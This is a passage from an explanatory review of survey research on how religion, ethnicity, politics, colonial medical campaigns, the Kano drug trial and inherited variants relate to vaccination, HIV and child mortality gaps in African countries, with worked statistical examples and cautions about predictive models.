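Before adjustment, Muslim children had significantly lower coverage in nine countries. Adjustment removed the gap in Cameroon and Guinea-Bissau, leaving the seven countries in Costa and colleagues' abstract: Nigeria, Chad, Ethiopia, Côte d'Ivoire, Benin, Uganda and Sierra Leone. Burkina Faso is arguably an eighth, because its small gap became significant after adjustment. Muslim children had higher coverage in Liberia and Mozambique. Each country's sample included fewer than 200 Muslim children, but the difference was significant before and after adjustment.

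Poverty and schooling explain much of the gap in Nigeria, where vaccination coverage was 62% lower among Muslim children than among Christian children before adjustment and 27% lower after it, the largest change in any of the 15 countries. They cannot explain the gap in Uganda, where Muslim women were richer, better schooled and more likely to live in urban areas than Christian women, yet fewer of their children had all their vaccines. Muslim women were also richer in Chad, but their children's coverage was little more than a third of that of Christian children. In Mozambique, Muslims were worse off than both Christians and followers of traditional religions, but their children had the highest coverage.

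The results are not adjusted for region or ethnic group, so they may compare a Muslim family in one part of a country with a Christian family hundreds of kilometres away. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that access to vaccines varies by place. In Nigeria, where Muslims are concentrated in the poorer north, some of the remaining 27% could come from differences between regions.

The study also counted children who had received none of the four vaccines. In Nigeria, 50.9% of Muslim children had received none, compared with 17.0% of Christian children; in Chad, the figures were 32.5% and 5.2%. The largest ratio, almost ten to one, was in Guinea-Bissau, but it is a poor guide to the size of the problem because only 0.4% of the 322 Christian children there, or one or two children, had received none.

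Followers of traditional religions were numerous enough to compare with other groups in four countries. Their children were clearly less likely to have all the basic vaccines in Togo, where 49.1% had them, but about as likely as other children in Mozambique.

### Zero-dose children in 66 countries

In *Religious affiliation as a driver of immunization coverage*, Santos, Cata-Preta and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to 159,063 children in 66 low- and middle-income countries, 34 of them in sub-Saharan Africa. They looked at which children were "zero-dose", meaning they had received no dose of vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis.

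Among all the children pooled together, the zero-dose rate was 37% higher for Muslims than for Christians. This figure mixes differences between religions with differences between countries. When children were compared only with others in the same country, the Muslim rate was 137% higher. Adjusting for wealth, the mother's schooling and urban or rural residence reduced this to 76% (confidence interval 59% to 95%).

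The 76% figure pools African countries with others in Asia, Latin America and eastern Europe, so it is not an estimate for Africa. Each country is weighted by its number of young children, so the most populous countries affect it most. In individual countries, the zero-dose rate was significantly higher among Muslims than among Christians in 11 and significantly lower in three, two of them African (Congo-Brazzaville and Mozambique) and the other Suriname.

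Santos and colleagues also conclude that the gaps between religions are smaller among richer families. In the poorest fifth of households, 33.4% of Muslim and 16.4% of Christian children were zero-dose, a difference of 17 percentage points. In the richest fifth, the figures were 9.3% and 4.5%, a difference of about 5 points. The relative gap is about the same, however, with the Muslim rate roughly double the Christian rate in both fifths.

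### Differences among Christians in Zimbabwe

Both studies put all Christians in one category, although churches differ in what they teach about medicine. Zimbabwe's Apostolic churches, which combine Christian and traditional African practices, emerged in the east of the country in the 1930s. Many teach that illness is God's will and that using modern medicine shows a lack of faith, though some branches accept vaccination. *Vaccine receipt and vaccine card availability among children of the apostolic faith* (Kriss, Goodson and colleagues, 2016) used the 2010–11 DHS to compare 462 Apostolic children aged 12 to 23 months with 597 others.

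Among the Apostolic children, 61% had all their basic vaccines and 16% had none, compared with 68% and 9% of other children. Interviewers saw a vaccination card for 63% of Apostolic children and 72% of the others.

Apostolic families were also poorer and more rural. About 40% of Apostolic women had no secondary schooling, compared with 24% of other women. Three quarters lived in the countryside, compared with just over half of the others, and 47% were in the poorest two fifths of households, compared with 27%. Yet adjusting for these differences, and for the mother's age and literacy, barely changed the gap in the odds of having no vaccines, which were 84% higher for Apostolic children before adjustment and 83% higher after it. The odds that an interviewer saw a card remained 32% lower. The difference in completing all the vaccines was not significant before or after adjustment.

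Among Apostolic children, 19% in towns had received no vaccines, compared with 15% in the countryside. The urban sample was small, but the difference is another reason to doubt that remoteness was the main cause.

Rates also differed among the other churches. Only 4% of Catholic children had no vaccines, compared with 13% of Protestant children, which was close to the Apostolic rate. The survey included only 63 Catholic children, so the 4% represents two or three of them. These differences between churches may explain why Santos and colleagues found higher zero-dose rates in Zimbabwe among Christians than among followers of traditional religions or people with no religion. They probably counted Apostolic families as Christian, which would have raised the Christian rate.

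Because of the missing cards, the vaccination records of Apostolic children depend more on their mothers' memory. A model trained on these records would therefore have less reliable labels for Apostolic children than for other children. The survey also does not distinguish between Apostolic branches, so the 16% is an average across branches that forbid vaccination and branches that accept it.

### HIV and the order of the groups

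The religious groups with the lowest vaccination coverage do not always have the worst health in other respects. *Temporal Dynamics of Religion as a Determinant of HIV Infection* (Manzou, Schumacher and Gregson, 2014) compared HIV prevalence among adults at 12 sites in eastern Zimbabwe. It separated churches such as the Anglican and Roman Catholic from "Spiritual" churches, a category of faith-healing churches that includes Apostolic ones. The table gives the percentage of adults with HIV in each group.

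| Religion | Men, 1998–2000 | Men, 2003–05 | Women, 1998–2000 | Women, 2003–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglican, Catholic and similar churches | 17.5 | 13.2 | 24.1 | 18.3 |
| Spiritual churches | 14.4 | 12.7 | 25.6 | 21.6 |
| Traditional religion | 26.7 | 24.6 | 35.4 | 32.6 |
| No religion | 23.8 | 20.2 | 37.5 | 30.7 |

In the first round, men in Spiritual churches had about 30% lower odds of HIV than men of similar age, schooling and marital status in Anglican, Catholic and similar churches. They also reported fewer sexual partners, and the difference in HIV was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for partners and drinking. By the second round, men in Spiritual churches no longer had lower odds, apparently because men in the other churches had reduced their number of partners faster. Among churchgoing women, HIV was about as common in Spiritual churches as in the others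 in the first round, but significantly more common by the second.

Some of this change may reflect who joined. More than half of the women in Spiritual churches at the second round had joined within the previous five years, and 23.2% of these newcomers had HIV, compared with 16.9% of longer-standing members. One in ten women who joined a Spiritual church gave sickness as the main reason, compared with one in fifty who joined the Anglican, Catholic and similar churches. A church known for healing can therefore have more sick members because people join when they are already ill. Manzou and colleagues had no data on the Johane Marange Apostolic church, because the church barred members from giving blood samples for testing.

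Across 118 developing countries, *Male circumcision, religion, and infectious diseases* finds less HIV where Muslims make up more of the population, and also where more men are circumcised. The pattern between countries does not necessarily hold between people in the same country. Among men in Guinea-Bissau, according to *The when and how of male circumcision and the risk of HIV*, 8.2% of Muslims and 6.2% of non-Muslims had HIV in 1996. In 2006, the figures were 9.2% and 5.9%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but there is no sign that Muslims had less HIV.

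### Separating religion from ethnicity

In northern Nigeria, Muslim mothers are more likely than Christian mothers to have lost a child, but in the south they are less likely. Adebowale, Yusuf and Fagbamigbe (2012) compared the two groups in *Survival probability and predictors for woman experience childhood death in Nigeria*, using the 2008 DHS. In the north, 50.0% of Muslim mothers and 38.4% of Christian mothers had lost a child, compared with 26.2% and 31.4% in the south. After adjustment for age, schooling, wealth and residence, Muslim women's odds were 47% higher than Christian women's in the north and 27% lower in the south. The paper's model for the whole country puts their odds 16% higher, which understates the difference in the north and reverses it in the south.

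The measure is crude because the model does not adjust for the number of births, and a woman with eight children has more chances to lose one than a woman with three. This could exaggerate the gap in the north, since Adebowale and colleagues note that northern women, who are mostly Muslim, have more children, but it does not obviously explain the gap in the south.

Ethnicity may explain much of the reversal. Ahmed, Adebowale and Palamuleni (2024), in *Bayesian spatial analysis of incomplete vaccination among children aged 12–23 months*, describe the Hausa-Fulani of the north as mostly Muslim, the Igbo of the south-east as mostly Christian, and the Yoruba of the south-west as about evenly split between the two religions. Southern Muslims are therefore likely to be Yoruba, whose children had the best survival of the main groups in the 2008 survey. Southern Christians include the Igbo and many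 smaller peoples as well as Yoruba, so comparing the two religions in the south partly means comparing the Yoruba with other ethnic groups.

A simple model shows why overlap of this kind is hard to undo. Suppose a child's risk of missing vaccination is

*risk* = *a* + *b* × Muslim + *c* × Hausa,

where "Muslim" and "Hausa" are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the data contain only Hausa Muslims and Igbo Christians, the first group's risk is *a* + *b* + *c* and the second's is *a*. The data then fix the sum *b* + *c*, but not how to divide it. If the gap is 30 percentage points, a model that puts all 30 on religion fits exactly as well as one that puts all 30 on ethnicity. More records of the same kind would not help. A handful of Hausa Christians would make the calculation possible, but the answer would then depend on a few unusual families.

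The Yoruba are more useful because they include large numbers of both Muslims and Christians who share a language and a region. The difference between Yoruba Muslims and Yoruba Christians gives an estimate of *b* without comparing the Yoruba with the Hausa. That estimate would still be for the Yoruba only, and the reversal between north and south suggests it may not apply to the Hausa.

None of these studies makes that comparison directly, but published averages show that Yoruba Muslims must differ greatly from Muslims elsewhere in Nigeria, at least in child marriage. In *Ethnicity, religious affiliation and girl-child marriage*, 46% of Muslim girls and 7% of Christian girls had married as children, but only 3.0% of Yoruba girls had. If half of those Yoruba girls were Muslim, at most about 6% of Yoruba Muslim girls could have married as children, even if no Yoruba Christian girl had.

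A direct comparison would also have a weakness, because Yoruba families can change religion. In *Exploring survey data for historical and anthropological research*, Nolte, Jones and colleagues (2016) report strong evidence of a slow shift from Islam to Christianity in south-west Nigeria since 1963. If better-educated or more urban families were more likely to convert, Yoruba Christians would have healthier children today even if neither religion affected child health.

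Two newer Nigerian studies adjust for more of the families' circumstances. In the 2018 DHS, Ahmed and colleagues found that 37% of Christian and 17% of Muslim children had received all nine vaccine doses the study counted. After adjustment for region, schooling, wealth, antenatal visits, place of birth and other factors, Muslim children's odds of incomplete vaccination were only 8% higher, with an interval from 15% lower to 38% higher. In a second model in the same paper, their odds of complete vaccination were 26% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a real gap remains possible. Adjusting for antenatal visits is also questionable. If some families avoid clinics out of distrust, they will miss both antenatal care and vaccines, and the adjustment will hide the effect of that distrust.

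Akinjeji, Fasawe and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants and gaps influencing zero-dose immunization and maternal Health service utilization*, interviewed 1,958 women in six Nigerian states in early 2024. They found that 29.6% of Muslim and 10.8% of Christian children had never had a routine vaccine. Religion was not significant in their adjusted model, which included state and ethnic group, but that model predicted a combined measure of maternity care and vaccination rather than vaccination alone. Only two Christian women had received no care at all, too few for a reliable comparison. The ethnic data also look doubtful, because 45% of Yoruba children had no vaccines, compared with 11% of children in Lagos, which is in the Yoruba south-west.

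Ghana offers a simpler example of how a religious group's average can be a poor guide to an ethnic group within it. *Inequities in accessibility to and utilisation of maternal health services in Ghana* reports that Muslim women gave birth in health facilities less often than Christian women did. The Hausa are mostly Muslim, yet only 13% of Hausa women had given birth at home, the lowest share of any ethnic group in the study.

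### Which explanations the surveys can test

Researchers have proposed reasons for the vaccination gaps that include poverty, lack of schooling, distance, religious doctrine, the advice of religious leaders, and distrust of governments or foreign medicine. Household surveys record wealth and schooling well enough to test the first two. Results from Nigeria support them, but results from Uganda and Zimbabwe do not. Santos and colleagues caution that if religion influences how long girls stay at school, adjusting for schooling removes part of religion's own effect.

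The effect of distance can be only partly tested, because both multi-country studies used urban or rural residence, which is a poor substitute for the journey to a clinic. The surveys also offer indirect evidence, because they distinguish children who never start their vaccines from those who start and do not finish. Children whose families reject vaccination altogether will usually have no doses. Long journeys, missed appointments and clinic shortages should also leave many children with some doses but not all. The next table shows starting and finishing separately, using percentages calculated from the published figures.

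| Country and group | Had at least one vaccine | Of those, had all basic vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe 2010–11, Apostolic | 84% | 73% |
| Zimbabwe 2010–11, others | 91% | 75% |
| Uganda 2016, Muslim | 98% | 49% |
| Uganda 2016, Christian | 99% | 60% |
| Nigeria 2018, Muslim | 74% | 23% |
| Nigeria 2018, Christian | 91% | 40% |

In Zimbabwe, nearly all of the gap comes from children who never started vaccination, which fits outright refusal by the stricter Apostolic branches. In Uganda, almost every Muslim child had at least one vaccine, so a general rejection of vaccination cannot explain why fewer finished. In Nigeria, Muslim children were less likely both to start and to finish, so refusal alone is unlikely to explain the gap. These patterns are suggestive at best, because a family may never start if it lives very far from a clinic, and a mother may lose confidence and stop after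 a first injection gives her baby a fever.

The effect of doctrine is harder to test because the surveys record affiliation, not belief. Santos and colleagues cite a review of religious teachings that found vaccine refusals rarely have a basis in scripture and more often come from beliefs that spread within a community. Researchers could test the effect of a particular church's teaching if a survey had a code for that church, but most surveys have only broad categories.

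The surveys also do not record what religious leaders advise. The best evidence in these studies on their influence comes from Zimbabwe's 2010 measles campaign. Government officials met Apostolic leaders, and health workers visited members' homes. According to a later survey, the campaign reached an estimated 97% of Apostolic children. The leaders' support may have persuaded parents, but the home visits or the measles outbreak that prompted the campaign could also have done so. Among those the campaign missed, 29% gave religion as the reason.

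Distrust has a documented history in northern Nigeria. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 1996 drug trial in Kano as a continuing barrier to vaccination there. In a 66-country poll that Santos and colleagues describe, Muslims were 30–40% less likely than Christians to call vaccines important, safe and effective. But 98% of respondents in Saudi Arabia, all of them Muslim, said vaccines were compatible with their religious beliefs, while Muslims in Nigeria raised more objections. Such polls can measure distrust, but they do not show whether the people who expressed doubts had left their own children unvaccinated. To find out, interviewers would have to ask the same parents about their trust in vaccines, their journey to the clinic and whether it had vaccines when they arrived, and check each child's vaccination card.

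## Why groups differ: evidence from political change, history and biology

A change in policy can close a health gap between groups within a few years if the gap comes from where the government put its clinics. Medicine may reduce the harm from an inherited difference, but a policy change like this will not close the gap it causes. A predictive model does not distinguish between these causes. Suppose that children in one group are 20 percentage points more likely than others to miss their vaccines, and that 15 of those points come from distance to a clinic. If new clinics narrow the gap by 10 points, the model will still add 20 points to the predicted risk of every child in the group, when 10 would now be right, until someone retrains it on a newer survey.

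Adjusting for wealth and schooling cannot settle why a gap exists, so some researchers have looked for events that changed life for one group and not for others, such as a coup or a medical scandal. Most of them use a method called difference-in-differences, which in its simplest form is

effect = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*B*₁ − *B*₀),

where *A*₀ and *A*₁ are the affected group's rates before and after the event, and *B*₀ and *B*₁ are everyone else's. If infant deaths fall from 12.0% to 10.0% of births in a new president's ethnic group and from 10.0% to 8.4% in the rest of the country, the estimated effect of the new president is −2.0 + 1.6, or −0.4 percentage points. Anything permanent about a group, such as its climate or its genes, cancels out. The method assumes that without the event both rates would have changed by the same amount, and most objections to these studies give reasons why they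 might not have.

### Presidents and their ethnic groups

In their 1998 working paper, Brockerhoff and Hewett argue that child mortality is lowest in groups close to political power. In Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya and Niger, where nearly all heads of state since independence had come from one or two groups, early child mortality in those groups was at least a third lower than in others. But in Ghana and Uganda, where power had changed hands several times, the groups with lower mortality were the descendants of precolonial kingdoms, the Ashanti and the Baganda. These two cases suggest that wealth and position acquired long ago can matter more than who is president now. The comparison also cannot show whether power or the health advantage came first, since a group that is already rich and healthy may be more likely to produce presidents.

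Franck and Rainer (2012), in *Does the Leader's Ethnicity Matter?*, tested whether children fare better when their country's leader shares their ethnicity. They studied 18 African countries that had had leaders from at least two ethnic groups, and used mothers' birth histories to find out which of 1.17 million children had survived to their first birthday. They compared children born under a leader of their mother's ethnicity with other children, allowing each ethnic group its own long-term trend. Infant mortality averaged 10%, and was 0.37 percentage points lower under a leader from the mother's group, or about four fewer deaths per 1,000 births. People whose primary school years fell entirely under a leader of their own ethnicity were 2.25 percentage points more likely to have attended school.

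These are averages, and the effects differ greatly between countries. The reduction in infant mortality was between one and three points in Burkina Faso, Cameroon and Uganda, though some of these estimates are imprecise. Franck and Rainer found no sign of favouritism in Guinea or Mali.

Their account of Congo-Brazzaville shows how quickly a group's position can change. The country's first two leaders after independence were Kongo, from the south, and Kongo children were well ahead of Mbochi children from the north in primary schooling. In 1968 Marien Ngouabi, a Mbochi officer, took power in a coup. By 1975 the government was spending nearly 8% of national income on education. Ngouabi and his Mbochi successors hired teachers and built schools in the north, and gave Mbochi students most of the financial aid. Mbochi children soon overtook the Kongo, while other groups that had started at about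 the same level as the Mbochi remained behind. A model trained on people who went to school before 1968 would have wrongly predicted that the next generation of Mbochi children were unlikely to finish primary school.

One objection to the 18-country result is that a group may gain power because it is already becoming richer, which would have improved its children's survival anyway. To check this, Franck and Rainer matched each child with the leader in power two years after the birth. The effect nearly vanished, so infant mortality does not seem to have started falling before the new leader arrived. This check cannot rule out other changes that came at the same time as the new leader, such as the end of fighting in the leader's home region.

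Kudamatsu (2007), in *Ethnic Favoritism*, addressed this problem by studying a nearly accidental change of president. Guinea's first president, Ahmed Sékou Touré, a Malinke, died unexpectedly in March 1984. Eight days later, army officers seized power, and the highest-ranking, Lansana Conté, became president. Conté was a Sousou, but the plotters included members of several other ethnic groups, and he seems to have owed his rank to military success. Using Guinea's 1999 DHS, Kudamatsu compared babies born to the same mother before and after the coup, so that lasting differences between mothers could not affect the result.

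In districts where most people were Sousou, infant mortality fell by 2.3 points more than elsewhere after 1984. But mortality in those districts was already falling faster, and the effect disappeared once Kudamatsu accounted for each district's own trend. Sousou babies also gained nothing relative to other babies in the same district. Weak evidence suggests that their mortality rose by 2.9 points relative to their neighbours' after multiparty elections began in 1993.

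Kudamatsu does not consider the result conclusive. The survey recorded where mothers lived in 1999, not where their children were born, so it may place some births in the wrong district. Some Guineans also returned from exile after Touré's death, though not in very large numbers. But Franck and Rainer found nothing in Guinea either, so the two studies differ only on how typical the country is. One of Kudamatsu's explanations is that a military ruler needs the army's support more than that of ordinary members of an ethnic group. Franck and Rainer's comparison provides little support for this explanation, because neither the level of democracy nor the frequency of coups explained why favouritism was stronger in some countries than in others.

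A better explanation of the mixed results may be that favours reach people in different ways in different places. In *Who Benefits?*, Beiser-McGrath, Müller-Crepon and Pengl (2020) studied 1.5 million births in 22 African countries between 1960 and 2013. They counted a mother as represented if anyone from her ethnic group held real power in the government, whether as president or in another post. They also estimated the share of each district's population that belonged to the groups in government. The table shows the estimated change in infant deaths per 100 births, compared with a child whose mother's group is out of government and who lives in a district where hardly anyone is represented. The average across the data is 10.8 deaths per 100 births.

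| Mother's ethnic group | District where few people are represented | District where nearly everyone is |
|---|---|---|
| In government | −1.5 | About −1.5 |
| Not in government | 0 (baseline) | −1.8 |

The pattern fits a government that builds clinics and roads where its supporters are the majority, which helps everyone there, and gives jobs or handouts to its supporters elsewhere. A model with a single weight for each ethnic group cannot represent this, because it gives the mother's group the same effect in every district, even where only the ethnic makeup of the population around her matters.

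Migration could produce part of the same pattern. Beiser-McGrath and colleagues knew only where each mother lived at the time of the interview, so if better-off families had moved to districts that a new government favoured, those districts would appear to have had healthier children all along. Educated people are the most likely to make such moves, so the researchers repeated the analysis without mothers who had gone beyond primary school. The effects shrank somewhat but did not disappear.

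Both teams express their results as years of normal progress, but the results are less comparable than they seem because the teams use different rates of progress. Franck and Rainer equate their effect with about three years of progress, using a decline in infant mortality of 0.1 points a year. Beiser-McGrath and colleagues use a decline of 0.2 points a year, and at that rate Franck and Rainer's effect would equal less than two years.

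Individual ministers may matter as much as presidents. Widmer and Zurlinden (2022), in *Ministers in Favoritism Too*, found that in 36 African countries between 2001 and 2015, fewer infants died in a region while the health minister was someone born there. Children of rural or unschooled mothers benefited most. Because the study used ministers' birthplaces rather than their ethnicity, it suggests that some favouritism that appears ethnic is loyalty to a home region. Soumahoro (2017), in *Ethnic Politics and Ebola Response in West Africa*, links each additional percentage point of an ethnic group's proportional share of cabinet posts in Guinea and Sierra Leone to 5% fewer confirmed Ebola cases. Kudamatsu, by contrast, found no favouritism in Guinea, but that study measured ordinary infant survival, not the emergency response to an epidemic. Where the virus happened to start could also explain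 some of the pattern in Ebola cases.

It is less clear whether leaders still favour their own groups on this scale. *Explaining ethno-regional favouritism in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025) combines the DHS with the Afrobarometer, a series of opinion surveys. It confirms that people who share the president's ethnicity benefit mainly where their group is a local minority. But their advantage is weaker in jobs, possessions and access to infrastructure, which an outsider could check, than in their own ratings of their living conditions and public services. People may feel better off because the president shares their ethnicity, without receiving much. If so, a model trained on survey answers about the quality of care could reproduce differences in political mood as if they were differences in care.

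### Forced injections in central Africa

The last section's comparison of religious groups did not establish how much of the vaccination gap comes from distrust. In central Africa, researchers have traced some distrust of medicine to colonial doctors. Between 1921 and 1956, French military teams screened villagers for sleeping sickness, a lethal disease spread by tsetse flies, in Cameroon and what are now Chad, the Central African Republic, Congo-Brazzaville and Gabon. They forced villagers, often at gunpoint, to undergo examinations that included blood tests and spinal taps. One of their main drugs, atoxyl, contained arsenic and left up to a fifth of patients partly or completely blind. Later teams injected whole villages with Lomidine, which could cause gangrene and turned out not to prevent the disease.

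Lowes and Montero (2021), in *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa*, used French military archives to count how many years teams had visited each area. They compared these counts with DHS data from 1994 to 2014. On average, children under five had received about half of nine vaccine doses. In areas visited for 15 years, which was typical, the share was 5.8 percentage points lower than in otherwise similar areas with no visits. People in the visited areas were also 5.4 points more likely to refuse a finger-prick blood test from the survey team, a large difference given that only 4.8% of the whole sample refused.

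The French did not choose villages at random, and they may have gone most often to places where people would have avoided doctors anyway. Lowes and Montero therefore used how well the soil suits cassava compared with millet, which affected the number of visits but should not otherwise affect vaccination today. Villagers soak cassava in water to remove its poison, which brings them close to tsetse flies. The crop also needs less cleared land, leaving more of the bush where the flies live. Colonial doctors had noticed that sleeping sickness was common where people grew cassava.

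This method is called instrumental variables. In its simplest form, the estimate is a ratio:

effect of one year of visits = (difference in vaccination between cassava and millet areas) ÷ (difference in years of visits between them).

Suppose areas with good cassava soil had three more years of visits and vaccination rates 2.5 points lower. Each year of visits would then have lowered vaccination by 0.83 points, and 15 years by 12.5 points. Lowes and Montero's actual estimate for 15 years is also a 12.5-point drop, along with an 8.2-point increase in blood test refusals.

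The estimate is valid only if cassava soil affects vaccination solely through the campaigns. Cassava areas might also, for instance, be poorer or harder to reach. Cameroon provides a check, because Britain governed part of it and did not run these campaigns there. Within 50 kilometres of the old colonial border, cassava soil predicted lower vaccination and more refusals only on the French side. If cassava itself were responsible, it should have made a difference on both sides.

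People may also refuse a blood test for reasons other than distrust, such as fear of learning that they have HIV. But refusals of anaemia tests, which are much less frightening, followed the same pattern. The vaccination data do not show whether local clinics had vaccines to give. In Cameroon and Gabon, people in heavily visited areas reported no more difficulty reaching a clinic than others, yet they used health services less. They were no less likely to trust their neighbours, the police or local government, so the effect seems specific to medicine.

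Ethnic groups seem to have passed down this memory. In Cameroon's 2004 survey, people were more likely to refuse a blood test if the teams had often visited their own ethnic group, even after allowing for the exposure of other groups living around them, which also mattered. A model trained on such data could treat avoiding health care as a trait of some ethnic groups, when it may be a response to what doctors did to their grandparents.

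Christian missions were another early source of Western medicine, but the evidence about their effects on health today is harder to interpret. Lowes and Montero cite Cagé and Rueda, who found a correlation between past exposure to missionaries and HIV prevalence. Missionaries chose where to settle, so the places near their stations may have differed from others from the start. The French medical campaigns also made fewer visits to areas with more missions, so people who lived near missions in these five countries were less likely to have experienced forced injections. An analysis that leaves out the campaigns could attribute greater trust in medicine near missions to the missions themselves, when the campaigns had reduced trust elsewhere.

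### The drug trial in Kano

In northern Nigeria, distrust has a more recent source. During a meningitis epidemic in 1996, the American company Pfizer tested a new antibiotic, Trovan, on children at a hospital in Kano. It gave 100 children Trovan and gave 100 others an established drug, allegedly at a third of the recommended dose. Eleven children died, five of them in the Trovan group, and others were left disabled. Parents said nobody had told them the treatment was experimental. One Kano mother told African Arguments that her six-year-old son lost his hearing after taking the drugs.

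Pfizer maintains that it ran the trial with the Nigerian government's full knowledge and that Trovan saved lives. A government-appointed panel held the company responsible for the deaths and found that it had not obtained informed consent. About 11% of recorded patients died in the epidemic as a whole, compared with 5.5% of the children in the trial. The lower death rate in the trial gives some support to Pfizer's defence on the deaths, although the trial patients may have been less ill or better cared for. The death rates have no bearing on whether the children's parents consented.

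The story became widely known in December 2000, when the Washington Post published an investigation. Protests followed, and in 2003 religious leaders in five northern states organised a boycott of polio vaccination that lasted more than a year. Archibong and Annan (2023), in *'We Are Not Guinea Pigs'*, estimated the effect on routine vaccination. They compared children of Muslim mothers with children of non-Muslim mothers, both for births before the trial and for births after the newspaper's report. They excluded births in between because word of the trial may already have spread among Muslims. They also allowed for changes that affected everyone in a state in a given year.

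The next table gives the percentage-point change in vaccination among children of Muslim mothers relative to other children. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Vaccine | All districts | Districts where Muslims are a minority | Districts where Muslims are the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | −6.7 | −6.0 | −2.6 (−9.3 to 4.1) |
| Diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis | −5.9 | −7.9 | 0.1 (−7.3 to 7.5) |
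| Polio | −4.0 | −5.9 | −1.4 (−8.5 to 5.7) |
| Measles | −5.3 | −7.3 | −1.1 (−8.0 to 5.8) |

Archibong and Annan conclude that the fall came from mothers in Muslim-minority districts, perhaps because they rely more on religious networks for news and advice. This would be surprising, since the boycott took place in the mostly Muslim north. They report that the effects in the two kinds of district differ significantly, at the 5% level or better, but their published standard errors do not seem to support this. In a simple calculation from those errors, which treats the two kinds of district as separate samples, the difference is not significant for any of the four vaccines. The design is also poorly suited to measuring what happened in Kano, where about 99% of people are Muslim and there are few others to compare them with. Archibong and Annan found a significant fall among mothers with some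 schooling but not among mothers with none, but these estimates are also too imprecise to show a real difference between the two groups.

The surveys have no vaccination records for children born between 1991 and 1997, so the "before" group was born between 1985 and 1990. This raises a more serious doubt about the main result, because Muslim and non-Muslim vaccination rates could have diverged during the 1990s for unrelated reasons. Two findings count against that explanation. Vaccination of Muslim children dropped sharply around 2001, and their mothers kept seeing nurses and midwives during pregnancy. The mothers did see doctors less, which Archibong and Annan attribute to doctors leaving the poorer north.

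### Malaria, sickle cell and kidney disease

Some differences between ethnic groups appear to be inherited. The best-known African example is the lower rate of malaria among the Fulani. From the 1990s, researchers in Burkina Faso compared Fulani villagers with Mossi and Rimaibé villagers who lived close enough to be bitten by much the same mosquitoes. The Fulani carried malaria parasites less often, had fewer attacks of malarial fever and had more antibodies against the parasite. Researchers have since reported similar results from comparisons of the Fulani and the Dogon in Mali.

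Ancestry seems more likely to explain the Fulani's lower malaria rates than differences in how they live, such as the fact that many keep cattle and drink more milk than their neighbours. The Rimaibé, many of whom descend from people the Fulani once enslaved, share the Fulani language and many Fulani customs, but their malaria rates resemble those of the Mossi. Researchers have not identified all the genes involved. Sickle cell, the best-known inherited protection against malaria, does not explain the difference, because it is rarer among the Fulani than among their neighbours.

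Inherited protection against one disease does not guarantee better health overall. In the 2021 Nigerian survey that Madichie and colleagues analysed, Fulani women were more likely than others to have lost a young child. A model trained only on malaria data from Burkina Faso would underestimate the risk of death for Fulani children in Nigeria, while one trained on Nigerian deaths could miss their protection against malaria. The label "Fulani" also covers tens of millions of people in many countries, some of whom have mostly non-Fulani ancestors.

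Sickle cell shows the problem more exactly, because the variant is known and a blood test can detect it. Carriers, who inherit one copy, are usually healthy and have strong protection against severe malaria. People who inherit two copies have sickle cell disease, which without treatment kills many children before they are five. The variant is common where malaria has been intense for many generations, including parts of Arabia and India, and rare in the Ethiopian highlands. Its distribution therefore follows the history of malaria more closely than it follows ethnic groups.

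Suppose that 25% of adults in one ethnic group are carriers, compared with 5% in the rest of the population. If two carriers have a child, the chance that it inherits two copies is one in four. For a couple from the high-risk group whose carrier status is unknown, the chance of an affected child is

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1.6%,

and for a couple from the rest of the population it is 0.06%. The ethnic label therefore carries real information, since one risk is 25 times the other. But neither figure is right for any actual couple. After a blood test, the risk is 25% if both partners are carriers and practically zero if they are not. In the high-risk group, about 94% of couples fall into the second category.

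Using ethnicity to decide whom to test can also miss most carriers. If the high-risk group makes up a tenth of the population, 1,000 adults would include 25 carriers in that group and about 45 outside it. Testing only the high-risk group would miss nearly two thirds of the carriers.

The gene APOL1 presents a similar problem for kidney disease. It produces a protein that kills many of the parasites related to sleeping sickness. Two variants, G1 and G2, seem to have spread in West Africa because they extend this protection, but people with two copies, in any combination, have a higher risk of kidney disease. If these variants make up 40% of the copies of the gene in a population, about 16% of people will have two, and most of them will never develop kidney failure. The variants are common in southern Nigeria and Ghana and rare in Ethiopia, so the single term for black patients that some kidney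 formulas have included combines populations with very different risks. Even an accurate ethnic label cannot distinguish between siblings, one of whom may have two copies and the other none. Labels from MICS data can also give a married woman her husband's ancestry instead of her own.

### How much of the gaps these causes explain

None of these studies tried to work out how much each cause contributes to the gap between groups, but their results allow rough comparisons. Franck and Rainer found that sharing the leader's ethnicity reduced infant mortality by 3.7% on average. Brockerhoff and Hewett found that early child mortality was at least a third lower in politically powerful groups than in others. The 3.7% reduction would account for about a ninth of a gap that size, and the larger effects that Beiser-McGrath and colleagues found, of 14% to 17%, would account for up to half. These comparisons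 are generous, because the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups in a country is usually much wider than a third.

In another respect these estimates are too low, because difference-in-differences removes the effect of everything permanent about a group, including the roads, schools and hospitals that earlier governments left behind. If the Kikuyu benefited from decades of investment around Nairobi, most of that benefit would not show up as an effect of who was president in the year a child was born. These studies estimate the effect of a change of leader, which is only a minimum for the effect of politics over a century.

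The Kano scandal seems to explain a modest part of Nigeria's religious gap in vaccination. In the 2016 data, the share of children with none of the basic vaccines was 34 points higher among Muslims than among Christians. Even if the 6.7-point fall in tuberculosis vaccination had lasted in full, it would amount to about a fifth of that gap. In central Africa, the two estimates imply that a group whose area the French teams had visited for 15 years would have a vaccination rate 6 to 13 points lower than a similar group they never reached. That is enough to explain the whole gap between some pairs of groups, but it is not evidence about countries without such campaigns. We also can't add these shares together, since a government may neglect a region whose people already distrust its clinics.

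Inherited variants probably explain little of the overall difference in child deaths. In the sickle cell example, about 16 of every 1,000 children in the high-risk group would have the disease, compared with fewer than one elsewhere. If all of them died before age five, the difference would be about 15 deaths per 1,000, while the gap between the highest and lowest of Nigeria's four ethnic categories was 77. Carriers' protection against malaria would make the difference due to sickle cell even smaller. Timing also counts against a genetic explanation, because the frequency of a variant hardly changes in 20 years, and the Djerma of Niger went from a large survival advantage to the country's highest child mortality in about that time. Niger was one of the countries where Brockerhoff and Hewett linked low mortality to control of the presidency, so a loss of power is a plausible cause, though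 nobody has tested it.

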